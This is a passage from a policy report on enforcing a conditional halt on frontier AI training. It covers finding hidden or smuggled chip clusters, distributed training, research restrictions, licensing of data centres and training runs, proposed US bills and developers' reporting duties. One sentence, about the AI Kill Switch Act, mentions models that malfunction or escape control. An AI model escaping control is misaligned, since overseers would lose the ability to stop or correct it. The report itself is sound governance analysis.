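| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few packaged air-conditioning units | Very many ordinary commercial buildings | 290 days |

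A 10,000-chip facility stands out because it has unusually large cooling equipment for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 100-chip facility is harder to spot this way because it fits in a 12-metre container and needs a kind of air-conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

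The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses don't prove much, since a program that could spot half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere between about 3,000 and 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

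False alarms would also take up officials' time. In a country with five million commercial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave them 5,000 addresses to check.

These results assume that the owner is not trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can entirely rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively conceal them, although they think facilities near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues expect that a site with strong security that is underwater or otherwise hidden would be hard to find through satellite images, suppliers' records or inspections.

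Electricity records can also help find data centres, which draw nearly constant power, unlike most commercial buildings. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but a load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out from those of ordinary businesses. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads, so someone has to visit the site to rule them out. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. They add that sites with hundreds of thousands of chips need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images.

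Power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state can withhold. Scher and colleagues do, however, expect governments to share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. Power monitoring also fails if the site generates its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity. A state could therefore run a very large cluster off the grid, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

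### Smuggled and untraced chips

Smuggling is the best-studied source of chips that might end up in undeclared clusters. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seems to handle. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second a median of 700,000, but each range spans roughly a factor of ten, so the two were almost certain to overlap. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling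 that becomes public. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and allowed for anything between 10% and 80%.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024. Aqib Zakaria extended that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used it for part of its dealer model. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

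Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations had not been through a court when Epoch AI counted them, and the missing chips may not all have gone to China.

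At the small end of the market, a Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Clusters of that size are far too small for satellites to detect, but they can still show up in procurement records. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified at least 56 restricted chips in the procurement contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes over six and a half months, often within large orders for many other products.

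Smuggled chips are missing from American records but may not be hidden from the Chinese government. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so if Beijing joined a treaty and wanted an accurate register, its officials could probably find many of the smuggled ones by asking dealers and buyers. The United States would then have to decide whether to believe what China reported.

Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could identify all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner. They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold for a ban in any of the proposals, in 29 days. However, that many chips would also draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and would be very hard to conceal.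 A hidden cluster of tens of thousands of chips, or many clusters with a few hundred each, is a more plausible danger.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about the search. Its Plan A describes a system in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in giant data centres and customer records would lead to the rest. The missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, three times the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month.

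A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The group says it remains very uncertain about this model. It also calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A halt would leave less room for hidden compute than Plan A, in which monitored developers keep advancing. If legal training stops altogether, a secret project with 300,000 chips could overtake the best permitted model within months.

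### What records and informants add

Officials depend on documents and people to find clusters that are too small to see in satellite images. Scher and colleagues rate these images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more and only somewhat useful at 1,000. Sales records, inspections and interviews still help at 100 chips. At that size, police can also pose as buyers or sellers to catch people who trade in undeclared chips.

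Sales records help most when officials can compare two sets. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an example from 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips. These customs data show which trade route to investigate, but not the address of a cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could expose a site whose chips were smuggled.

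Banks and tax authorities can look for payments that point to unregistered clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. This should work better against established companies than against smugglers because, as Barnett notes, smuggled chips may have no formal records.

The United States may also be tracking some shipments of AI servers. BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* relays a Reuters report that American authorities put tracking devices in them. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the reports as unconfirmed and quoted Nvidia's denial that it puts secret trackers in its products. Buyers in China reportedly search for the devices already, so this method will mostly catch buyers who don't check.

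Whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors can't detect. Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could be using this kind of human intelligence in less than a year. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that offering asylum to the informant's family may help when the project belongs to a state.

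Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as equally useful at every cluster size, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A simple calculation supports Koopmanschap and Barten. If each person who knows about a secret cluster independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 98% when 200 people know and 18% when ten do.

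### How the search weakens while the treaty waits

A detection system that is good enough when the treaty is signed may not be good enough when the halt is triggered. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, the size of cluster that officials must be able to find shrinks at the same rate:

years until the necessary cluster falls from N₁ to N₂ chips = ln(N₁ ÷ N₂) ÷ ln(g)

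Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes a month on 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the compute required falls threefold each year (g = 3, the slow end of the range Barnett cites), 1,000 would be enough after 2.1 years and 100 after 4.2 years. At g = 60, the fast end, those times shrink to about 7 and 13 months. Satellites would therefore begin to miss the relevant clusters within about two years at the slow rate, and before the first annual review at the fast rate.

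The calculation assumes that g stays constant, that the run still takes a month at the same utilisation, and that the better methods reach whoever runs the secret cluster and work equally well there. The last assumption may be too pessimistic. Scher cites research finding that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training, so a small project might gain less from them. But an operator willing to train for ten months instead of one already needs only a tenth of the chips.

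More efficient hardware makes the search even harder. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 5 megawatts instead of 10, which is in the range where nobody has tested the satellite program. More chips could also go missing as sales grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a constant share goes missing, the computing power lost each quarter grows at the same rate. With g = 3, the number of dangerous runs it could support grows 7.5 times a year.

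The search deadlines would also have to shrink. Scher and colleagues want officials to find clusters above 1,000 chips within ten days, those above 100 within 100 days, and the smallest covered ones within two years. By their figures, each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After one year at g = 3, a run a third as long would be equally dangerous, so officials would have about four days to find the 1,000-chip clusters. To do that, they would need a list of suspected sites drawn up beforehand.

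### Training spread over many small sites

Searching for big clusters is worthwhile only if dangerous training needs them. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates so often that they have to be close together on very fast connections. Newer methods let sites train separate copies of the model for many steps and combine them only occasionally. In his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) described a Google DeepMind method that made training across distant sites about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. He noted that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

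Barnett cites further work from 2026, by frontier companies and by smaller groups, but still treats training a dangerous model across small permitted clusters as a future possibility. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If a hundred such clusters could work together without any loss of efficiency, they would need about a week, and their chips would cost around $50 million in total. This would be illegal, since the draft counts chips networked for the same task as one cluster, but none of the hundred sites would be on the register.

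The simplest response in Barnett's list is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. When each site trains its own copy, it must hold the whole model and the working data for training, which take up several times as much space as the weights. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, and the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so such a cluster has just enough memory to store one of these models but not to train it in the usual way. The limit would need regular revision, because engineers are always looking for ways to save memory and a smaller model may one day be dangerous.

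If that is not enough, governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but they would then have to monitor many more owners. Internet providers could also look for patterns in the data that distant sites exchange. Barnett thinks a skilled operator might evade them, and any reduction in bandwidth leaves less traffic for them to detect. He also suggests assigning the search to intelligence agencies, which could track the people and money behind such a project without having to recognise its data traffic.

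### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the decline itself by restricting research into more efficient and more widely distributed training. Barnett believes that a halt of more than a few months would need some such restrictions, and that existing AI systems should remain available.

Tracking chips is a poor way to find out who is violating a halt. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one.

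It may be easier to monitor people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly. His 28 possible mechanisms also include whistleblower schemes, search warrants and automated reviews of companies' code. He guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to 10% would lengthen the 2.1 years at g = 3 to 21 years, and the 7 months at g = 60 to between five and six years. Both his guess and the assumption that progress would slow in proportion are speculative. AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, and anyone can copy a model, so interviews with human researchers will cover a shrinking share of it.

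Timing is a more basic problem for a conditional treaty. Research restrictions that are dormant until the trigger do not slow progress in the years before it. A government could bring them into force early, but it would be asking researchers to stop before anyone had found the danger that is supposed to justify the halt. Barnett's proposals for chips are easier to adopt in advance. He would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead, which would keep more chips where officials can watch them.

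### Search capacity to build in advance

Some of the search can wait until after the trigger because satellite companies keep old images. A government with trained analysts and working software could then search several years of images for large data centres under construction, which is when they are easiest to recognise. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab has led the development of a global set of labelled satellite images of heavy construction, which engineers can use to build and test software that searches large areas automatically.

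Sales records are easily lost. Companies close, resellers discard invoices, and a chip may change hands several times. A government that wants to trace today's chips in 2029 has to require sellers to keep their records now, and preferably collect copies. Laws that protect and reward whistleblowers must be in force before a halt is triggered, since an engineer at a secret site is unlikely to come forward on the promise of a future law. Officials also need the legal right to see electricity records by then, because a utility may otherwise refuse to hand them over. None of this requires new technology, and most of it would help enforce export controls even without a halt.

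Intelligence agencies may already know where some unregistered clusters are. They have better satellites than the public, along with informants and intercepted messages, but outsiders cannot tell how much they know about AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. Each of those sites could have up to about 100,000 H100s, so an intelligence agency that only matched Epoch AI's public work would be far from ready to enforce a halt.

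Scher and colleagues want governments to use their intelligence services before a treaty takes effect, so that each side has some idea of what the other should declare. If an agency then finds an undeclared site, it must be able to tell the officials who will visit the site, and perhaps a judge or a rival government, without exposing its source. Agreeing on how to do that could easily take longer than 29 days, which is enough time for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

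## Licences for data centres and large training runs

Officials who have found a cluster still need a legal ground for closing it. Without a licensing law, the state usually has to persuade a court that a particular training run is dangerous, even though the developer knows far more about the run than the state does. A licensing law forbids anyone to operate above a threshold without a licence. When the halt is triggered, the regulator suspends the licences, and anyone who keeps operating commits an offence. A prosecutor can prove the offence with the suspension notice and an electricity bill, without having to show that the run was dangerous.

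Suspending a licence can take time. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before suspending the licence. The act makes an exception where public health, interest or safety requires faster action, but a developer could dispute in court whether the exception applies. Congress could avoid that dispute by making the trigger sufficient grounds for suspension. A judge would then have to decide only whether the responsible institutes had made their finding, which takes much less time than deciding whether the finding was correct.

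If a licence only prepares for a halt, the regulator can grant it to every applicant who accepts the conditions. While the halt is not in effect, officials do not need to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the argument about AI licensing concerns a more demanding kind of licence, which requires officials to examine each model and make that judgement.

### Licensing the building, the developer or the run

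A data-centre licence applies to the site where someone can cut the power. Suspending it stops every tenant, including any the regulator doesn't know about. It also stops permitted inference on the same chips, so the licence should let the regulator suspend training alone and reserve full closure for operators who can't show that they have complied.

A developer licence covers a company's training runs on rented chips and those of its subsidiaries. One notice applies to all of these runs, and officials do not need to know where each one is. But they have to rely on the company to obey, and the licence does not cover a group that never applied for one.

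Licensing each training run separately is the most precise option. The developer states beforehand how many FLOP the run will take, which cluster it will use and when it will start, so when a halt is triggered, officials have a list of runs in progress and can leave other work alone. Developers might evade the requirement by dividing a run into stages that each stay under the threshold. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses this by counting the compute used for any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification towards the original run's total.

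These licences work better together. If a data-centre operator must see a customer's run licence before starting a job above the threshold, an illegal run requires two companies to break the law. That safeguard disappears when the developer owns the data centre, as several of the largest developers do.

*A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, requires a compute licence for clusters, a training licence for large runs and a further licence for substantially new uses of a model. The smallest cluster that needs a compute licence, 100 H100s, would take about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, where training licences begin, so the compute licence covers many owners who could never need a training licence. This would help a halt, because the regulator would already have power over those owners if the institutes lowered the threshold of the plan's training ban from 10²⁷ FLOP. The plan also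 limits each cluster to 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the limit makes the ban almost redundant at a single site. The limit would be harder for a conditional treaty to adopt than the licences, because frontier developers already train on clusters of 100,000 chips and would be restricted from the first day. Such a treaty could bring the licences into force and leave the limit inactive.

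Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building licences into the hardware. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid code from the regulator, so the regulator could enforce a halt by issuing no new codes. They liken measures that block a forbidden run in advance to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before anyone can fail to pay. They concede that not all the hardware mechanisms are ready. Paper licences are available much sooner, but someone has to enforce them.

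### Conditions to write in beforehand

A regulator has more leverage over an operator that is waiting for a licence than over one that has just received a stop order. The licence therefore has to include every condition officials will want in place when a halt is triggered.

| Condition | What the holder does beforehand | What officials gain on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to entry | Agrees that inspectors may enter at any hour | They lose no time seeking a warrant, and refusal is a breach in itself |
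| Installed monitoring | Fits meters to the power supply and network and shares the readings | They can see whether the load has dropped before anyone reaches the site |
| Tested shutdown procedure | Rehearses a stop in front of an inspector | They know how long a safe stop takes and can set a deadline that fits |
| Named responsible person | Keeps someone on call who has authority to stop the machines | They can serve the order by telephone, and they know whom to prosecute |
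| Immediate obedience | Accepts that a suspension binds on delivery, with appeal afterwards | Training does not continue during the hearing |

Britain already licenses nuclear sites on terms like these. One standard condition requires the operator to shut down any plant or process when the regulator directs, and to get the regulator's consent before restarting it. The condition requires nothing of the operator until the regulator uses it, so it is a close model for a dormant obligation.

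American AI developers have no comparable duty. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A supporter of the bill points out in a statement from Lieu's office that no law now guarantees that ability. The bill concerns models that malfunction or escape control, so a licence for a halt would need its own rehearsal, in which the operator stops a training run and inspectors confirm that it has stopped. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour's rehearsal on 100,000 chips costs $200,000 in lost computing. Developers already save copies of the weights at intervals, so they would lose only the work since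 the last copy.

Operators will object most to obeying first and appealing later. At the same rental price, a mistaken two-week suspension of 100,000 chips costs about $67 million. The law could promise compensation to operators who win their appeals, funded from licence fees so that officials don't hesitate to order a suspension because of the expense.

### Data centres built before the law

A licensing law has to cover existing data centres, because a halt triggered soon after the law passes will mostly concern them. But if the law makes them illegal until the regulator has processed their applications, officials will have to either ignore the law or close businesses that were operating lawfully before it passed.

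A provisional licence avoids both problems. The owner files the declaration the register requires and receives permission the same day to continue operating. Consent to entry, the named contact and the duty to obey a suspension apply immediately because they require no equipment. Meters and rehearsals follow by set dates, starting with the largest sites. After the filing deadline, any undeclared cluster is illegal, so officials who find one don't have to prove that anyone trained a model there.

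The regulator could then review the applications gradually. If each takes one official a week, about 30 officials could review every data centre above 10 megawatts in a year, even at the top of the Pilz and Heim estimates. Reviewing every site above 0.1 megawatts could take about 650 officials, so small sites should get a standard licence without individual review. Chip sellers and electricity companies could help enforce licensing by refusing new chips or larger grid connections to unlicensed sites.

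### Permits in use today

The Data Center Validated End User authorisation is the closest thing in US law to a data centre licence. Once BIS has approved a foreign site, exporters can ship controlled chips there without a separate licence for each order. The operator must keep the logs and file the reports that Avellar and Grunewald describe, and must also agree to visits by US officials. A halt would need some similar conditions.

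BIS can withdraw only the right to receive more chips. The chips already installed would keep running, and a site inside the United States needs no authorisation. The half-yearly reports are also too infrequent to reveal a month-long run. BIS could require operators, as a condition of each new approval, to stop training when notified. An operator who wanted next year's chips would then have a strong reason to comply, but one who expected the current run to be decisive would not.

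China's compulsory registration scheme for AI models covers only services offered to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that trains a model and only uses it internally does not have to register it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that providers must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. They conclude that Chinese regulation mainly addresses harmful content and security, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped.

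Enforcement also seems uneven. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the scheme, reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign whose targets included unregistered services. The figure doesn't show how many were unregistered, and most were probably small apps. But officials evidently had a large backlog nearly two years after the rules took effect, and could remove many products quickly once they decided to.

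The Chinese document closest to a conditional halt is a voluntary risk framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. According to Zhang and colleagues, crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development as well as on release. They want regulators to require developers to adopt such policies. If China did so, a developer would be legally required to stop at a danger sign it had defined in advance, but officials would still depend on the developer to report reaching it.

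### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how early in a model's life the regulator could act.

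| Proposal | What requires permission | What the regulator could stop | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | Work as an independent auditor of AI developers | Dangerous models | In the July text, developers acquire duties once they start a run above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Release of an advanced model | Release without approval | Indirect, since developers have less reason to train what they may not sell |
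| SAFE AI Act draft, Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Internal or external use, after government tests | Release, and dangerous models in an emergency | Limits on how fast capabilities grow and on the inputs to development |

Of the three, only the MONITOR Act contains a full licensing regime for models, but it would do little to enforce a halt because developers would need a licence only to sell access. A developer could finish a dangerous model and use it inside the company without one.

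The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, make developers keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is an input, so CAISI could presumably limit the size of a training run. The draft would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". A developer might argue that a half-trained model poses no immediate danger. These powers would also be a poor basis for a general halt, which would stop runs that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

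The FRONTIER Act would not license developers, but it would produce better records than the other existing American schemes. Under the July version, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, and the department would keep a public list of them, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version a visibility bill with an emergency authority attached.

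Two details of that version would make a halt harder to enforce. A developer counts as large only if it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not have to register. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives also allowed the regulator to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it, and any change would take at least 180 days to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after two years a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP could produce what takes 10²⁶ today, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new law. A later Congress could correct both details with a short amendment, but it would have to do so before the trigger.

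### Does the United States already have licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that it does. The evidence begins with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some critics already feared that the voluntary review would become licensing, according to a commentary in Lawfare. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has access to the document (2026,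 *The Many Open Questions*).

Conner's case rests on how the government treated two companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

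For releases, Conner is largely right. A company that waits for the government's approval and launches when it arrives behaves like a licence holder, even if it could in theory refuse. But the system lacks most of what a halt requires, including a published standard, conditions that companies accept in advance and a statute behind it. A clause in the order bars its use to create compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. A commentary in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute, and that the courts would soon have blocked the attempt.

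Export law is no better as a legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says that it is poorly suited to the release of models, and notes that in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. Export law would be even less suited to stopping a domestic training run, because the developer has not yet produced a model to export.

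The framework also operates too late, because officials get their 30 days with a model only after the developer has trained it. The administration might still persuade a company to stop a run by threatening its next release, and most companies would probably comply. But an unpublished understanding that the next president could drop would give rival governments little reason to halt their own training.

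### Objections to licensing

Licences for a dormant halt need not delay companies for long. Critics say that licensing slows American companies while their competitors carry on, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow innovation and benefit Chinese developers. In the only clear example so far, GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its limited preview and the reported approval, and a stricter regulator could take much longer. That delay comes from officials examining a model, which these licences would not require. The regulator could treat an application as granted if nobody objected within, say, ten days, because the conditions would bind the operator by law in any case.

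Letting developers proceed when the regulator misses a deadline would be dangerous in a scheme meant to judge safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for compulsory pre-release tests that would allow this if CAISI ran late. The requirement would then hold only if CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. A halt law should therefore provide that, once the halt is triggered, no run above the threshold may start or continue without the regulator's express permission.

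Licensing can also favour established companies, which have lawyers and spare staff to handle it. Exempting companies with low revenue protects newcomers but creates the gap in the July FRONTIER text. It would be safer to base the duties on the number of chips, with a one-page form for a university that has 100 and full monitoring for a company that has 100,000. A licensing law cannot do much about the halt itself, which would favour established companies more than the paperwork does, because they could go on selling the models they had already trained while newcomers could not train any.

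A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, because it hires from them and relies on them for information. The July FRONTIER text guards against this in auditors, who would lose their licences if they were no longer independent of the industry. If officials must grant a licence to anyone who accepts fixed conditions, companies gain little by influencing individual decisions. They would still gain a great deal by influencing the threshold and the trigger, so the law should leave those to a body that does not issue licences.

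Politicians could misuse the power too. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects any such control point to become a political tool for a later administration. Conner fears that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, and wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A duty to grant licences removes much of the discretion while no halt is in force. The power to suspend licences is more dangerous, and the law should allow its use only when the halt is triggered or a licence holder is proven to have breached the conditions.

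In the United States, licensing may also raise free speech questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. A data centre licence is probably easier to defend than a model licence, because it regulates machines and electricity regardless of what the owner computes. The government would strengthen its position by holding a hearing within days of suspending a licence, and it would not have to let training resume in the meantime.

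### How long licensing takes to set up

Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator had 180 days after enactment to write its main rules, and large developers had at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. In those 18 months, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete 18 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP one after another.

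Agencies often miss statutory deadlines like these. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. A licensing law that left the regulator to define "large training run" or "suspension" could be delayed in the same way.

Congress could shorten the wait by writing the threshold, the provisional licence and the duty to obey a suspension into the statute. The law would then cover existing data centres from the day it took effect, and the regulator would spend the next year or two on meters, rehearsals and individual applications.

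## Reporting duties of developers and cloud providers

A regulator can see from its licence files who may operate a large cluster, but not what is running on it today. Developers and cloud companies have to supply that information. Safety institutes need it to judge whether a model has reached the trigger for a halt, and enforcers need it to list the training runs they have to stop.

An institute deciding whether to trigger a halt needs detailed evidence about a few of the most capable models and can spend days studying it. Enforcers need only a few facts about each training run, but they need them for every run above the threshold, and the facts must be accurate on the day the halt takes effect. If a developer reports an alarming test result without the cluster's address, the institute can use the report, but enforcers cannot use it to locate the run.

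### What the reports must contain

For runs lasting about a month, a workable schedule would look like this:

| Information | Purpose | When officials need it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned FLOP, site, number of chips, start date and expected end | Listing the runs a halt covers and addressing the orders | Before the run starts, and within a day of any change |
| FLOP used so far | Seeing how near a run is to the threshold | Daily, by automatic message |
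| Location of saved copies of the model | Preventing anyone from resuming the run elsewhere | Weekly, and before any copy leaves the site |
| Results of capability tests | Judging the trigger | At fixed points, such as every tenth of the planned FLOP |
| Serious incidents | Judging the trigger | Within a day or two |

A halt has to account for the copies of a model that developers save during training, since a developer with a copy from day 20 of the 29-day run needs only nine more days on a similar cluster to finish.

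Test results are the hardest item to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing a test's prompts can significantly change a model's score, so developers have to report how they ran the test as well as the score. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Such a trial could easily take longer than the 29-day run, so institutes would have to carry it out on an earlier model and agree in advance which results from quicker tests count as the same sign of danger.

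Reports could also cover what companies intend to do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan would give the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. A public authority would look for gaps between the plans, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act as declared. For a halt, the useful plan is the developer's procedure for stopping a training run, including how long it takes. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because fixed triggers reduce their freedom to respond to competitors.

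### Why quarterly reports are too slow

Quarterly reports on training runs would have the same weakness as quarterly updates to the register, because a 29-day run can start and finish between two reports. If each report lists only the runs in progress on the filing date, a 29-day run that starts on a random day of a 91-day quarter has a 29 in 91 chance, about 32%, of appearing in one. Officials could also require developers to list completed runs, but they would learn of the other 68% of such runs too late to stop them.

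The longer the time since the last report, the more training officials may not know about. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, weekly reports leave up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP unreported, about a quarter of the total, while daily reports leave up to 3.5%. Weekly reports could miss all of a three-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips. Officials need notice before a run that short begins if they are to catch it.

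### Notification in the European Union

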